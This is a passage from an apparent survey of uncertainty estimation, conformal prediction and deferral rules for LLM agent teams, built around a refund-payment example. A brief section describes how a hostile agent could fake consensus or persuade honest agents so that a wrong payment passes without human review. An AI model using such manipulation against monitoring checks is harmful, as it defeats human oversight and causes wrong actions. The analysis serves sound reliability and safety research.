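| Stated probability | 49.0% | 63.4% | 84.2% | 62.4% | 55.9% | 45.3% |
| Success rate | 65.7% | 65.9% | 68.0% | 34.5% | 27.6% | 13.3% |
| Signed gap | −0.166 | −0.025 | +0.163 | +0.278 | +0.283 | +0.320 |
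| Signed gap after recalibration | −0.072 | −0.027 | +0.014 | +0.263 | +0.316 | +0.414 |

The model was too pessimistic at the start and increasingly overconfident later. Recalibrating with one curve fitted to all checkpoints brought the pooled error to 0.028, which looks almost perfect, but the late overconfidence remained. Checking the largest error at any one step would not have revealed the problem either. For the stated probability, that error was 2.3 times the pooled error, close to the ratio of 2.2 that a perfectly calibrated predictor typically gives on these runs.

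A more capable model did not fix this. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 71.7% of the same questions correctly, but its TC-ECE was 0.248, about twice the less capable model's. It was overconfident at every step, by 0.245 over the early checkpoints and 0.608 over the late ones, though there were only 13 late checkpoints. Its runs were so short and uniform that the step number was useless for ranking checkpoints (49.5%). The stated probability and the product of step confidences both ranked them reliably better.

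Qwen2.5-32B also answered chains of four unrelated questions, where a chain succeeded only if all four answers were right. It answered 150 chains in each of four conditions, which varied the subject (school mathematics or trivia) and whether the four questions shared one conversation or had separate ones. Lin and colleagues multiplied the model's stated confidences to predict whether each chain would succeed. The calibration error was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers but 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains. For mathematics chains in a shared conversation, the predicted success rate was 84% and the actual rate was 42%. Multiplying the model's actual accuracies would have predicted 37%, so overconfidence caused nearly all of the error.

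### Tests on long tasks

ALFWorld is a harder test because its runs can last 50 steps. Two small models tried 134 household tasks several times each. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 51.4% of 512 runs and Llama 3.1 8B in 31.7% of 416.

| Estimate of success | Qwen TC-ECE | Qwen Brier score | Qwen AUROC | Llama TC-ECE | Llama Brier score | Llama AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.209 | 0.300 | 53.3% | 0.650 | 0.595 | 29.3% |
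| Stated probability, recalibrated | 0.008 | 0.196 | 54.9% | <0.001 | 0.098 | 49.8% |
| Product of step confidences | 0.193 | 0.221 | 73.2% | 0.093 | 0.109 | 66.2% |
| Step number only | 0.021 | 0.168 | 75.5% | 0.009 | 0.089 | 76.8% |

Here the step number beat the stated probability on every measure for both models, and the differences were all reliable. This happened because successful runs end early while failing ones continue towards the step limit. Qwen averaged 16 steps and 96.7% success on the easiest type of task, and 46 steps and 13.5% success on the hardest. An agent's stated confidence added information beyond the step count for Gemini on HotpotQA but not for either model here, so a company can't assume that it will.

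Late overconfidence was much more consistent. Between the first ten steps and the last ten, the signed gap rose from −0.117 to +0.420 for Qwen and from +0.301 to +0.832 for Llama, and it rose in all four combinations of model and task. In contrast, the models' confidence in their individual steps was too low in both periods, and a little lower still towards the end. An evaluator who checks one of these numbers therefore learns little about the other.

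Lin and colleagues used ALFWorld's built-in planner, which computes how many steps remain to the goal, to find the first step in a run that increased this distance. On average, this step came about a third of the way through the run for Qwen and a fifth for Llama, and both models were about 85% confident in it. They later got back to their earlier distance from the goal in about six of ten such runs, but at most one in ten succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute the failures to the steps spent recovering, so a warning would have to come early to help.

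On the HotpotQA runs, marking more examples helped calibrate the estimates but did not improve their ranking, however many were marked. Recalibrated estimates were often better calibrated than the raw ones with 25 marked examples, and almost always with 200.

### Hard tasks or failing attempts

Even a score that beats the step counter may only reflect how difficult the task is. If refunds with discounts often go wrong, a score can get a good AUROC by being low for all of them, even if it doesn't distinguish failing attempts at a given refund from successful ones. To control for difficulty, Hathidara had the agent attempt each task several times and compared successful attempts only with failed attempts at the same task.

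In a further experiment on ALFWorld, the model learned from its own live runs. Four versions of the training raised the AUROC over the first three steps from 68.9% to between 73.7% and 79.0%, while the step number alone predicted no better than chance. But the AUROC did not reliably improve among runs of the same task, so the model had mostly learned to recognize earlier which tasks it would fail. On TextWorld, the AUROC within tasks did rise, by 7.0 points over the first three steps. It matters whether a measure detects bad attempts or only hard tasks, because starting again may rescue a bad attempt but won't make a task easier.

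### What the benchmarks lack

Most tests label every step of a failed run "failed", including the steps before anything went wrong. This is correct if the score is meant to predict the outcome, but not if it is meant to detect an error that has already happened. For error detection, *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) divides the run at the first serious error that the agent never corrects. Such labels take people a long time to produce. Oh and colleagues point out that runs can exceed a hundred steps and that a person may need a couple of hours just to understand the rules of a task.

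Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. On the retail tasks of τ²-bench, Oh and colleagues measured an AUROC of 59.7% for average log-probability with GPT-4.1, while Ma and colleagues reported 30.1% for sequence probability. These are different uncertainty measures, and the models may differ too. Some of the gap could also be chance, since a random score in Ma and colleagues' test got 47.2% on the retail tasks and 44.1% on the airline tasks, when the expected value is 50%. Benchmarks also become less useful as agents improve. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) left out the telecom tasks of τ²-bench because current agents solve nearly all of them, which leaves too few failures to predict.

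Lin and colleagues found no public dataset for comparing estimators on runs from several domains recorded under one protocol. Existing benchmarks each cover one part of the problem, such as how retrieved documents change uncertainty or whether a robot declines a task it shouldn't attempt. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, which appeared in October 2026, combines software repair, long specialist tasks and business applications in one test set, but it covers only single agents.

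All the experiments with TC-ECE also follow single agents. There seems to be no shared set of runs for teams, and the studies of UMAS, SAUCE, MATU and *PropUQ-MAS* each generated their own. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) did the same with teams of four small Qwen3 agents. Its method, IE-Prop, learns how an exchange between two agents changes the receiver's risk of error, depending on whether the sender was right or wrong.

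Their study includes a control that other tests of teams could copy, a predictor that uses the receiver's task, role and answer but none of the incoming messages. On mathematics and medical questions, IE-Prop beat this control in 46 of 54 settings, by about five points of AUROC on average, so the messages carried extra information. The comparison with *PropUQ-MAS* is less clear because Ganguly and colleagues had to rebuild that method. Even so, the rebuilt version sometimes beat IE-Prop with the largest of the three models, for instance by 78.3% to 72.3% for a chain of agents on school mathematics.

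They marked each agent by comparing its answer with the correct answer to the whole question. This would not work for the refund chain, because the searcher reports only a price and someone would first have to decide what counts as right, as with the steps of a single run. TC-ECE needs only the outcome of the payment, so it avoids this choice. A company could apply it with a checkpoint at every hand-off to learn whether the team's confidence was justified at each point, but it would not learn which agent made the mistake.

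## Guarantees that hold for chains and groups of agents

Conformal prediction provides a guarantee about how often the system will be wrong, which a score can lack even if it passes all of these tests. The method uses cases with known answers to build sets of answers that contain the truth at a chosen rate, and it works with any uncertainty score, even a poor one. Applying it to teams requires care because the basic guarantee covers one output at one time, while a team produces many outputs over several rounds.

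### Split conformal prediction

Suppose the company knows the correct amounts for 19 past refunds. For each new refund, it wants a set of amounts that contains the correct one 95% of the time. The most common version of the method, split conformal prediction, works as follows.

1. For every past refund, the system gives each possible amount a probability.
2. Each past refund gets a score, which is 1 minus the probability of the right amount. A high score means that the right amount got little probability.
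3. The company sorts the n scores and takes the one at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the share of misses it accepts and the brackets mean rounding up. Here the rank is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so it takes the largest score. Say this is 0.70.
4. For a new refund, the set contains every amount with a score of at most 0.70, which means a probability of at least 0.30.

If the system assigns probabilities of 0.55 to €150, 0.40 to €200 and 0.05 to €160, the set contains €150 and €200. If it assigns 0.90 to €150, the set contains only €150.

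The method assumes that the new case and the past ones are exchangeable, which means that every order of the 20 cases is equally likely. The new score is therefore equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks. The set misses the right amount only when the new score is the largest, which happens one time in 20. The probabilities don't have to be calibrated. With fewer than 19 past cases, the required rank would be higher than n, and the set would have to include every possible amount.

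### What the 95% promises

The guarantee applies to average coverage over all cases. If 80% of refunds are easy and their sets always contain the right amount, coverage for the other 20% can be only 75% and the average will still be 95%.

The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to sets with a single amount, which a company would want to pay automatically. Suppose 50 of 100 sets contain one amount and the rest contain several. All five misses could be among the single-amount sets, and then 10% of the automatic payments would be wrong.

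A small calibration set can also, by chance, produce a threshold that covers too few cases. With 19 cases, there is a 14% chance (0.9¹⁹) that the threshold will cover fewer than 90% of future refunds. With 1,000 cases, coverage is usually within about 1.5 percentage points of the target.

The refund chain shows what happens when the score misses an error. The searcher finds the wrong price 10 times in 100, and the right amount may then get no probability. Those cases have a score of 1. Since they make up more than 5% of the calibration set, the threshold will normally be 1 as well. Every set will then contain every possible amount, so the guarantee holds but the sets are useless. The company can at least see from this that something is wrong, provided that it took the right amounts from its payment records and not from the same price list.

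KnowNo, a 2023 method by Ren and colleagues, used conformal sets to decide when a robot should ask for help. A language model proposed several next actions with a probability for each, and the method used a conformal threshold to remove the implausible ones. If one action remained, the robot carried it out; otherwise, it asked a person. For example, if someone asks for "the bowl" and there are two on the table, the actions of fetching each bowl may both stay in the set, in which case the robot asks which one to fetch.

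### The cost of chaining

A chain works only if every stage is right. Suppose each of ten stages produces a set that contains the truth at least 95% of the time, so each misses up to 5% of the time. In the worst case the misses never coincide, and at least one stage misses in 50% of runs. The union bound therefore guarantees only that all ten sets contain the truth in at least 50% of runs. If the misses were independent, the figure would be about 60%.

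One way to guarantee 90% overall is to divide the permitted 10% error equally among the ten stages, so that each stage guarantees 99%. This makes the sets larger and raises the minimum number of calibration cases per stage from 19 to 99.

Kotte (2026), in *PASC*, calibrates the stages together instead. The method keeps only the highest score in each run:

s_max = max(s₁, s₂, …, s_K)

If a refund run has scores of 0.20, 0.65 and 0.10, its joint score is the highest, 0.65. A threshold above the highest score is above all the others too, so ordinary split conformal prediction on s_max covers all the stages at once. This holds however the stages depend on one another, because each complete run counts as one case. KnowNo had already used the same idea for multi-step robot plans, taking the lowest confidence in each plan as its score.

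Joint calibration has two drawbacks. Someone has to determine the right output of every stage for each calibration run, and all stages share one threshold. If the searcher's scores are usually high and the analyst's are low, the searcher's scores will determine the threshold, and the analyst's sets will be larger than necessary.

Kotte tested the method with 1,000 calibration cases and 500 test cases. The test used a chain of three older language tools that find names in news text, link them to database entries and assign each name one of 18 types.

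| Calibration | Joint coverage, 90% target | Joint coverage, 80% target |
|---|---|---|
| Each stage separately | 86.5% | 65.7% |
| Union bound | 93.4% | 88.7% |
| Joint score | 96.4% | 76.6% |

These results are weak evidence for the joint score, even though it looks best at the 90% target. By Kotte's theorem, its coverage there should lie between 90.0% and 90.1% unless many scores are tied, so 96.4% is a warning sign rather than an advantage. At the 80% target, its coverage fell short. The calibration and test cases were probably not exchangeable. In a check on the first stage alone with a 95% target, coverage was 90.6% on the original split but averaged 95.0% (standard deviation 1.3 points) when Kotte shuffled the two groups together.

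A more serious problem is that the experiment's scores use the probability of the label the tool predicted, while the method requires the probability of the correct label. A case therefore counts as covered whenever the tools were confident enough, even if they were wrong. On Twitter and Wikipedia text, the joint score reached 100% coverage, which Kotte presents as robustness. With these scores, 100% coverage means that the system accepted every case and gave no warning about the unfamiliar text. The mathematics of joint calibration is sound, but the method still needs to be tested with correct labels and with LLM agents.

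### Coverage for a debate's answer

Counting a complete run as one case also works for debates. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B debate multiple-choice questions for four rounds, with each agent giving a probability for every option in each round. The method averages these probabilities across agents and applies split conformal prediction to produce a set of answers. If the set contains one answer, the system acts on it. If it contains several, a person gets the list, and if it is empty, the case goes to full manual review.

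The guarantee requires exchangeable questions and a fixed debate procedure, but not independent or well-calibrated agents. Across all subjects and rounds, measured coverage was between 93.0% and 97.6% for a 95% target, and between 87.6% and 93.2% for a 90% target. Deviations of this size are normal for calibration and test sets of a few hundred questions.

Set size varied much more than coverage. In the last round, at the 95% target, sets averaged 1.01 answers in mathematics and 6.91 out of ten in law, which is too many to be much help.

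The sets flagged many cases of false consensus by containing more than one answer. On eight subjects from MMLU-Pro, 586 of 4,158 debates ended with all agents agreeing on a wrong answer. The sets flagged 81.9% of these debates, but also 31.9% of those that ended in agreement on the right answer. Acting only on unanimous answers that were not flagged would have reduced the error rate for unanimous answers from 14.6% to about 4%. The sets were much less useful in some subjects. In mathematics, they flagged only 11.4% of the wrong agreements, and in law they flagged 97.5% of the wrong ones and 95.9% of the right ones.

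Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple rule did about as well as conformal prediction. The rule, which was to act only when the leading answer had an average probability of at least 0.95, flagged 79.4% of the wrong agreements and 26.8% of the right ones. Conformal prediction adds the coverage guarantee and a list of plausible answers for the reviewer.

The guarantee applies to a round that the company chooses in advance. A system that stops as soon as a set shrinks to one answer has four chances to stop on a set that lacks the right answer, so the union bound guarantees only 80%. Calibrating every round at 98.75% would restore the 95% guarantee but make the sets larger. Stopping early worked fairly well in the tests even without this correction, with answers accepted before the last round being right 90.0% to 96.8% of the time, depending on the subject. In law, however, the system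 settled only 6.2% of the questions.

Other methods apply conformal prediction during the conversation between agents. Lin and colleagues mention CommCP, a 2026 method that filters the agents' messages. If each message has its own guarantee, the union bound again applies to the conversation as a whole. Debate-as-Optimization, from 2024, filters answers during a debate with a threshold that shrinks every round. Wang and colleagues point out that the standard guarantee doesn't cover this method because it assumes a fixed threshold.

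### Acting within an error budget

A company may care less about sets than about how often the system acts and is wrong. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) starts from a limit on this rate and lets the debate stop at any round.

After each round, the method summarizes the debate in two numbers, the average probability of the leading answer and its margin over the next one. It looks up the k calibration debates with the most similar numbers and computes a cautious estimate of the chance that the answer is right:

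L = q − b − √( ln(Tm/δ) / 2k )

Here q is the share of those k debates that had the right answer at that round, and b allows for differences between these similar debates and the new one. The last term allows for chance and depends on the number of rounds T, the number m of values the method tries for k, and the accepted probability δ that the estimate is too high. The system acts when L passes a threshold, and if that never happens, a person decides.

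The experiments used four rounds, δ = 0.03 and k = 128, 256 or 512. Even if all 512 similar debates were right, the last term would be 0.08, so L could not exceed 0.92. Wang and colleagues reserve another 0.05 for other risks, so the system could act only under a budget of at least about 13% wrong actions. That is far too high for payments that the company can't reverse. A smaller budget would need many more calibration debates.

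The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

- The debates are exchangeable, although the rounds within a debate may depend on one another in any way.
- The summary uses only what has happened in the debate so far.
- The allowance b is large enough.
- The two numbers don't hide too much. Two debates with the same summary may differ in reliability, but only up to a set limit.

The last two assumptions are hard to verify. Wang and colleagues offer checks that can expose a bad choice but can't prove that a choice is good, and they state that the guarantee is conditional. If one of these assumptions fails with some probability, that probability adds to the risk of a wrong action.

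On the four benchmarks with enough data, the system used 9% to 12% of its budget. This is weak evidence of safety, because the procedure had picked each budget so that the system would use at most 10% of it on training data. The budgets were also generous. On MMLU-Pro, the budget was 38%, but the debates' final answers were wrong only about 16% of the time, so a system that acted on every final answer would also have stayed within budget.

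The share of questions the system acted on and its accuracy on those questions are more informative. On MMLU-Pro, it acted on 71.1% of questions and was right on 93.9% of those. Simple confidence thresholds, tuned to act on the same share of questions, came within 1.6 percentage points of its accuracy on all four benchmarks. On two smaller and harder benchmarks, the procedure chose budgets above 75%, which Wang and colleagues treat as a sign that there was too little data to certify anything useful.

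### Sequential tests for ending a debate

Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, collects evidence until it is strong enough either way. Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, uses it to decide when a debate can end. After each round, a judging model gives a score s for how closely the agents agree. The test adds up

Λ = Σ ln [ f₁(s) / f₀(s) ]

where f₁ and f₀ describe how likely each score is in debates that are ready to end and in debates that are not. If a is the accepted rate of false acceptance and b that of false rejection, the debate ends with acceptance when Λ reaches ln((1 − b)/a), and with rejection when it falls to ln(b/(1 − a)). For a = 5% and b = 10%, the bounds are 2.89 and −2.25.

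Suppose each round gives a favorable signal that is right 70% of the time. Each signal adds about 0.85 to the total, the same as a vote from an agent with that accuracy. The total is 2.55 after three rounds and 3.40 after four, so the test accepts in the fourth round. This is valid only if the rounds are independent. A wrong answer gets a favorable first signal 30% of the time. If the agents then repeat themselves, the test will accept it, so the false acceptance rate will be 30% instead of 5%.

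Morandi found milder effects in simulations with a 5% limit on each error rate. Both rates were below 2% when rounds were independent, but rose to 6.5% and 7.2% when the correlation between rounds was 0.6. Real scores may not separate the two kinds of debate as well as the simulated scores did.

In its basic form, the test detects only whether the agents have converged, not whether they are right. For the experiments with real models, Morandi therefore fitted f₁ to debates that ended with the right answer and f₀ to those that ended with a wrong one. Three agents, running on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered about 200 questions from each of two benchmarks. Both error limits were 5%, and debates lasted at most eight rounds.

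| Method | School mathematics: accuracy | School mathematics: model calls | General knowledge: accuracy | General knowledge: model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote, no debate | 99.0% | 3 | 94.4% | 3 |
| Five rounds | 99.0% | 15 | 93.8% | 15 |
| Sequential test | 97.0% | 4.1 | 94.2% | 32 |

None of the differences in accuracy is statistically significant, so a simple vote was as good as any debate and used less compute. On the general-knowledge questions, the sequential test ran to the limit 99.5% of the time. The judge's scores averaged 0.95 for wrong debates and 0.93 for right ones, so they contained almost no evidence about correctness. A company could learn this from the 40 calibration questions before running long debates, which is probably the test's best use here. The calibration for mathematics is also doubtful because, if 99% of answers are right, 40 questions contain fewer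 than one wrong debate on average, so f₀ must rest on very little data.

### E-values for continuous checking

Wald's test needs exact models of both kinds of debate. The e-value is more flexible because it needs a model only of the null hypothesis, the claim under test. As Lin and colleagues explain, an e-value E is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The chance that E reaches 1/α is then at most α. With a suitable sequence of e-values, the chance that any of them ever reaches 1/α is also at most α, so a company can check after every case and stop at any time. An ordinary test with a 5% error rate doesn't allow this, because ten independent checks would produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time.

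Suppose the company audits randomly chosen refunds to test the claim that at most 10% are wrong. It starts with E = 1, then multiplies E by 3 for each wrong refund and by 7/9 for each right one. If exactly 10% are wrong, the average factor is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1, so E does not grow on average. After four wrong and five right refunds, E is 3⁴ × (7/9)⁵, or about 23. This is above 20, so the company can reject the claim with a false-alarm risk of at most 5%, no matter how often it has checked E.

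Averaging e-values is also a safe way to combine dependent evidence, because the average is itself an e-value. If three monitors that read the same messages report 30, 6 and 3, the average is 13, which does not raise an alarm. Multiplying them would give 540, but the product is valid only if each factor has an expected value of at most 1 given everything before it.

This condition is hard to meet in debates. Testing the claim that a consensus is wrong requires knowing how likely a mistaken group is to produce each new message, given the conversation so far. A mistaken group might argue for ten rounds or agree at once because one agent was persuasive, and no accepted model describes how often each happens. Lin and colleagues therefore list e-values for agents' dialogue as an open problem. Random audits avoid this difficulty because they use only outcomes.

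### Influence, changing inputs and hostile agents

The guarantees differ in which conditions they tolerate.

| Guarantee | Agents influence one another | Cases change after calibration | One agent is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint calibration of stages | Kept | Lost | Lost, unless calibration included the same attacks |
| Conformal sets for a debate, at a fixed round | Kept | Lost | Lost, unless calibration included the same attacks |
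| Acting within an error budget | Kept if the extra assumptions hold | Lost | Lost, unless calibration included the same attacks |
| Sequential test of a debate | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| E-value from random audits | Kept | Kept | Kept if the agent can't affect the audits |

When cases change, the loss of coverage depends on how many are new and how badly the system handles them. If a fifth of refunds now concern a new product, and the sets for those refunds contain the right amount only half the time, overall coverage falls from 95% to 86%. No one can detect this drop from the sets alone. Kotte suggests extending joint calibration by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones, but this requires knowing how the cases have changed.

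A hostile agent can choose its attack after seeing how the system works, so past cases are of little use for predicting future ones. Morandi notes that an agent could make a wrong answer look like a consensus and end the debate early, but has not tested this.

The hostile agent can do more damage to a conformal set if it can persuade the other agents. Suppose, as in the first example, that an amount needs a probability of at least 0.30 to be in the set. Two honest agents give €150 a probability of 0.9 and €200 a probability of 0.1, while a hostile agent gives €200 a probability of 1. The averages are 0.60 for €150 and 0.40 for €200, so both amounts stay in the set and a person decides. But if the hostile agent's arguments lower the honest agents' probability for €150 to 0.4, the average for €150 falls to 0.27. The set then contains only €200, and the company pays the wrong amount without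 asking anyone.

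## Deciding when to continue, ask, stop or hand over

In the previous section, the company used conformal sets to decide whether to pay a refund or send the case to a person. A team usually has more options, and each reduces some kinds of uncertainty but not others.

| Response | Uncertainty it can reduce | In the refund team |
|---|---|---|
| Look up evidence | Missing facts, unreliable or outdated tool results | Find what the customer paid in the payment records |
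| Ask the user | Unclear or incomplete requests | Ask which subscription she cancelled |
| Call another agent | Doubt about one agent's work, if the other has better skills or different sources | Have an agent with access to the records check the price |
| Replan or go back | Errors inherited from earlier steps | Discard the €480 and repeat the calculation |
| Block an irreversible action | None by itself, but it leaves time for the other responses | Hold the payment |
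| Defer to a person | Doubt that the person has the knowledge or authority to settle | Ask a manager whether the policy covers a set-up fee |

Lin and colleagues match sources of uncertainty to responses in much the same way. They also describe capability gating, which bars an agent in advance from whole classes of irreversible action, based on how risky those actions are. For example, the company could forbid the team to pay more than €50 without approval, however confident the team is. This limits the damage when the confidence scores are wrong.

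### Thresholds and deferral

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) traces the simplest rule for holding back to Chow's work in 1957 on classifiers that can decline to answer. Say a wrong answer costs 1, a right one costs nothing, and declining costs λ, which is less than 1/2. If the answer is right with probability p, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p. Chow's rule is therefore to answer when

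p ≥ 1 − λ

If a wrong refund costs 100 and handing the case to a person costs 10, then λ is 0.1, and the system should pay the refund only when p is at least 0.90. For an agent in the middle of a run, p is the estimated chance that the run will succeed. The threshold depends only on the costs, but the rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated. An overconfident model like GPT-5.6 Sol would meet this threshold on almost every question.

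Chow's rule gives declining a fixed cost, but the person who takes over can also be wrong. Learning to defer, which Madras and others introduced in 2018, includes that person's errors. The system learns its answers and its hand-over rule together by minimizing

E[(1 − r(x)) · L_system(x) + r(x) · (L_expert(x) + c)]

where r(x) is 1 if the system hands over case x and 0 if it doesn't, L is the loss from an error, and c is the cost of asking. The best rule hands over a case only if the system's expected loss is greater than the expert's expected loss plus c.

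Suppose the refund system has a 30% risk of error on a fee that the policy doesn't mention, and the reviewer would be wrong 25% of the time. Handing over has an expected cost of 25 + 10 = 35, compared with 30 if the system decides, so the system should keep the case. On another refund, the system's risk of error is only 15%, but the reviewer can open the customer's receipt and is wrong just 1% of the time. Handing over then has an expected cost of 1 + 10 = 11, compared with 15 for the system, so the reviewer should take the case. Under Chow's rule, the system would have handed over both cases.

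Lin and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Mozannar and Sontag that some common training objectives based on confidence can fail to produce the best rule for when to hand over, even with unlimited data. Mozannar and Sontag solved this by treating "hand over" as one more possible answer.

### Intervention advantage

During a run, the benefit of asking for help also depends on what has already happened. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, therefore compare the possible actions directly. Let Q_i(h) be the expected utility of action i after history h, with all costs included. The intervention advantage is

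A_i(h) = Q_i(h) − Q_continue(h)

and the system should intervene when it is positive.

Suppose two refund runs each have a 30% risk of failure, a failure costs 100, and asking the customer costs 10. In the first run, the company has not yet paid, and the customer's answer would cut the risk to 5%. Asking lowers the expected cost from 30 to 5 + 10 = 15, an advantage of 15. In the second run, the company has already paid and can rarely correct the payment, so the customer's answer would cut the risk only to 28%. Asking raises the expected cost from 30 to 28 + 10 = 38, an advantage of −8.

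No threshold on the risk can be right for both runs, since both have a risk of 30%. Recalibration doesn't help, because it changes both risks to the same new number. Lin and colleagues point out that Chow's rule works where declining is the only alternative and has a fixed payoff, because then the advantage of declining always rises with the risk.

Zhang and colleagues replayed ALFWorld runs by two small models up to a chosen point, then tried every option from there: letting the agent continue, giving the task to an expert, or quitting. Where the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. They then trained the same kind of predictor on the same features with different targets. When trained to predict failure, its decisions fell short of the best option by an average of 0.51 units of utility, compared with 0.09 when it was trained to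 predict the utility of handing over. Recalibrating the agent's confidence reduced its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not improve the decisions.

The expert in these tests always knew what to do, so Zhang and colleagues also ran 300 new tasks with GPT-5.4 taking over from the small models.

| Policy | Tasks handed over | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over when failure looks likely | 48% | 37% |
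| Choose the action with the best predicted outcome | 35% | 45% |
| Always hand over | 100% | 40% |

Choosing by predicted outcome therefore needed fewer hand-overs and succeeded more often. But the best policy scored only 0.03 higher than quitting every task immediately, on a scale that gave +1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 for quitting, with small penalties for steps and hand-overs. Zhang and colleagues also can't say how much of the gain came from better hand-overs and how much from knowing when to quit. The improvement was small on mathematics and factual questions, where the only help was a second check by the same model.

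### When help does harm

An intervention can also ruin a run that would have succeeded. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a simple condition for when it pays. Let p be the share of runs that fail without help, r the share of those that the intervention rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it ruins. The success rate changes by

p · r − (1 − p) · d

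which is positive only if p is greater than d / (r + d).

A small model trained to predict failure during a run reached an AUROC of 94% on new tasks. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or added a warning to the agent's context. On the factual questions of HotpotQA, neither method improved any of the three agents tested. For MiniMax-M2.1, even the least harmful version lowered the success rate from 64.0% to 38.5%.

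A company can estimate p, r and d on a small pilot before switching on such a monitor. In a pilot of 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed about 89% of the time, and the intervention rescued 12% of failures and ruined 56% of successes. The failure rate was above the threshold of 82%, so the condition predicted a small gain. On all 202 tasks, the best version raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. The estimate of d was unreliable, though, because only about five of the 50 pilot tasks succeeded without help. Neither intervention gave the agent new facts about its task, so a response that does, such as checking the payment records, may not cause the same harm.

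Even in a failing run, it is hard to find the step where help would work. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) took 1,864 recorded runs by Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6-35B and intervened at every step except the last. They tried four kinds of help: self-reflection, a critic's feedback, an action chosen by a stronger model, and advice based on past failures. They let the run finish after each intervention, which gave about 82,000 outcomes.

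On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, uncertainty scores identified failed runs with an AUROC of up to 73%. But within a failed run, ranking the steps by uncertainty barely matched ranking them by how much help at each step improved the result. When the help was advice based on past failures, the best score, P(True), had a median correlation of only 0.15. P(True) was also among the weakest at identifying failed runs, so a team that chose its score by AUROC would have rejected the one that best indicated when to help. Helping at a random step of a successful run lowered the average task score by up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen, on a scale from 0 to 1.

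Li and colleagues then trained a monitor on the measured outcomes and limited how many successful runs it could disturb. It improved results in all 12 settings they tested, by 1 to 26 points and 7.8 on average. It also beat the strongest of five earlier uncertainty-based methods in 11 settings. The largest gain came from a version that waits until the run ends and then goes back to an earlier step, which the refund team can't do after a payment.

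Some errors need no intervention because the agent corrects them itself. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that models differ in how well they do this, so a monitor also has to predict whether the current agent will recover.

### Acting before it is too late

Waiting can bring evidence that makes a question unnecessary. For the unpaid refund with a 30% risk, asking now has an advantage of 15. Suppose the next lookup will show whether the risk is really 5% or 55%, with equal probability. If it is 5%, the team need not ask. If it is 55%, asking cuts the risk to 5% and gains 55 − 5 − 10 = 40. Waiting is therefore worth 20 on average, 5 more than asking now.

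This assumes the agent doesn't pay in the meantime. If there is a chance q that the agent pays first, after which asking no longer helps, waiting is worth only 20(1 − q). Once q exceeds 25%, asking immediately is better. Putting a hold on the payment makes q zero, so a hold can be valuable even though it provides no information about the price.

In sequential deferral, the system decides at every step whether to hand over. Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ReDAct*. A cheap model proposes each action, and a more expensive model chooses the action for that step instead whenever the perplexity of the proposal exceeds a threshold. They used 100 earlier runs to set the threshold so that the expensive model would take over about five times per run, or on roughly 15% of steps. The results for 400 ALFWorld tasks were as follows.

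| Who chose the actions | Success rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B alone | 68.3% | $9.22 |
| Qwen3-80B, with random steps to GPT-5.2 | 77.0% | $14.15 |
| Qwen3-80B, with uncertain steps to GPT-5.2 | 80.8% | $16.25 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 78.3% | $45.21 |

Deferring the uncertain steps matched GPT-5.2 at about a third of the cost. However, deferring steps at random produced more than two thirds of the improvement. Choosing them by uncertainty score added 3.8 points, which is not much more than the margins of error.

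Late calls are a bigger problem when actions are irreversible. In ALFWorld, most calls to GPT-5.2 came late, because the cheap model became more uncertain as a failing run went further off course. In the refund chain, a late call could easily come after the payment. A fixed check before every payment would be safer than waiting for the score to rise.

When a task is harmless to repeat, it can be better to let the agent finish. In *Last Step Matters*, Li and colleagues found that, on long research tasks, retrying low-confidence runs after they finished worked better than intervening during them.

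### Choosing what to ask

A team that decides to ask the customer also has to choose a question. Lin and colleagues describe a rule that picks the one with the highest expected information gain. If θ is what the user wants and h is the conversation so far, the gain from question q is

H(θ | h) − E[H(θ | h, q, answer)]

where H is entropy and E averages over the possible answers. The agent asks only if the best question's gain is worth the trouble of asking.

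Suppose the customer has two subscriptions, A and B. The team assigns a 50% probability to her having cancelled only A, 25% to only B, and 25% to both, which gives 1.5 bits of uncertainty. On average, "Did you cancel both?" would remove 0.81 bits, "Did you cancel only A?" would remove 1 bit, and "Which did you cancel?" would remove all 1.5.

The most informative question is not always the most useful one. If A and B cost the same and have the same number of months left, the answer to "Did you cancel both?" is enough to settle the amount. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* describes a training method that accounts for this by rewarding questions that reduce uncertainty and also make later tool calls more reliable. In *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, Suri, Mathur and colleagues measure uncertainty over the values that a tool call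 needs, and separate uncertainty about what the user wants from the model's own uncertainty.

A separate agent can also do the asking. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) had one agent look for missing information while another wrote code. They tested the pair on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, after making the instructions incomplete. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair solved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. The pair asked little on simple tasks and more on complex ones. The higher score alone doesn't show how much of the gain came from better questions and how much from having a second agent.

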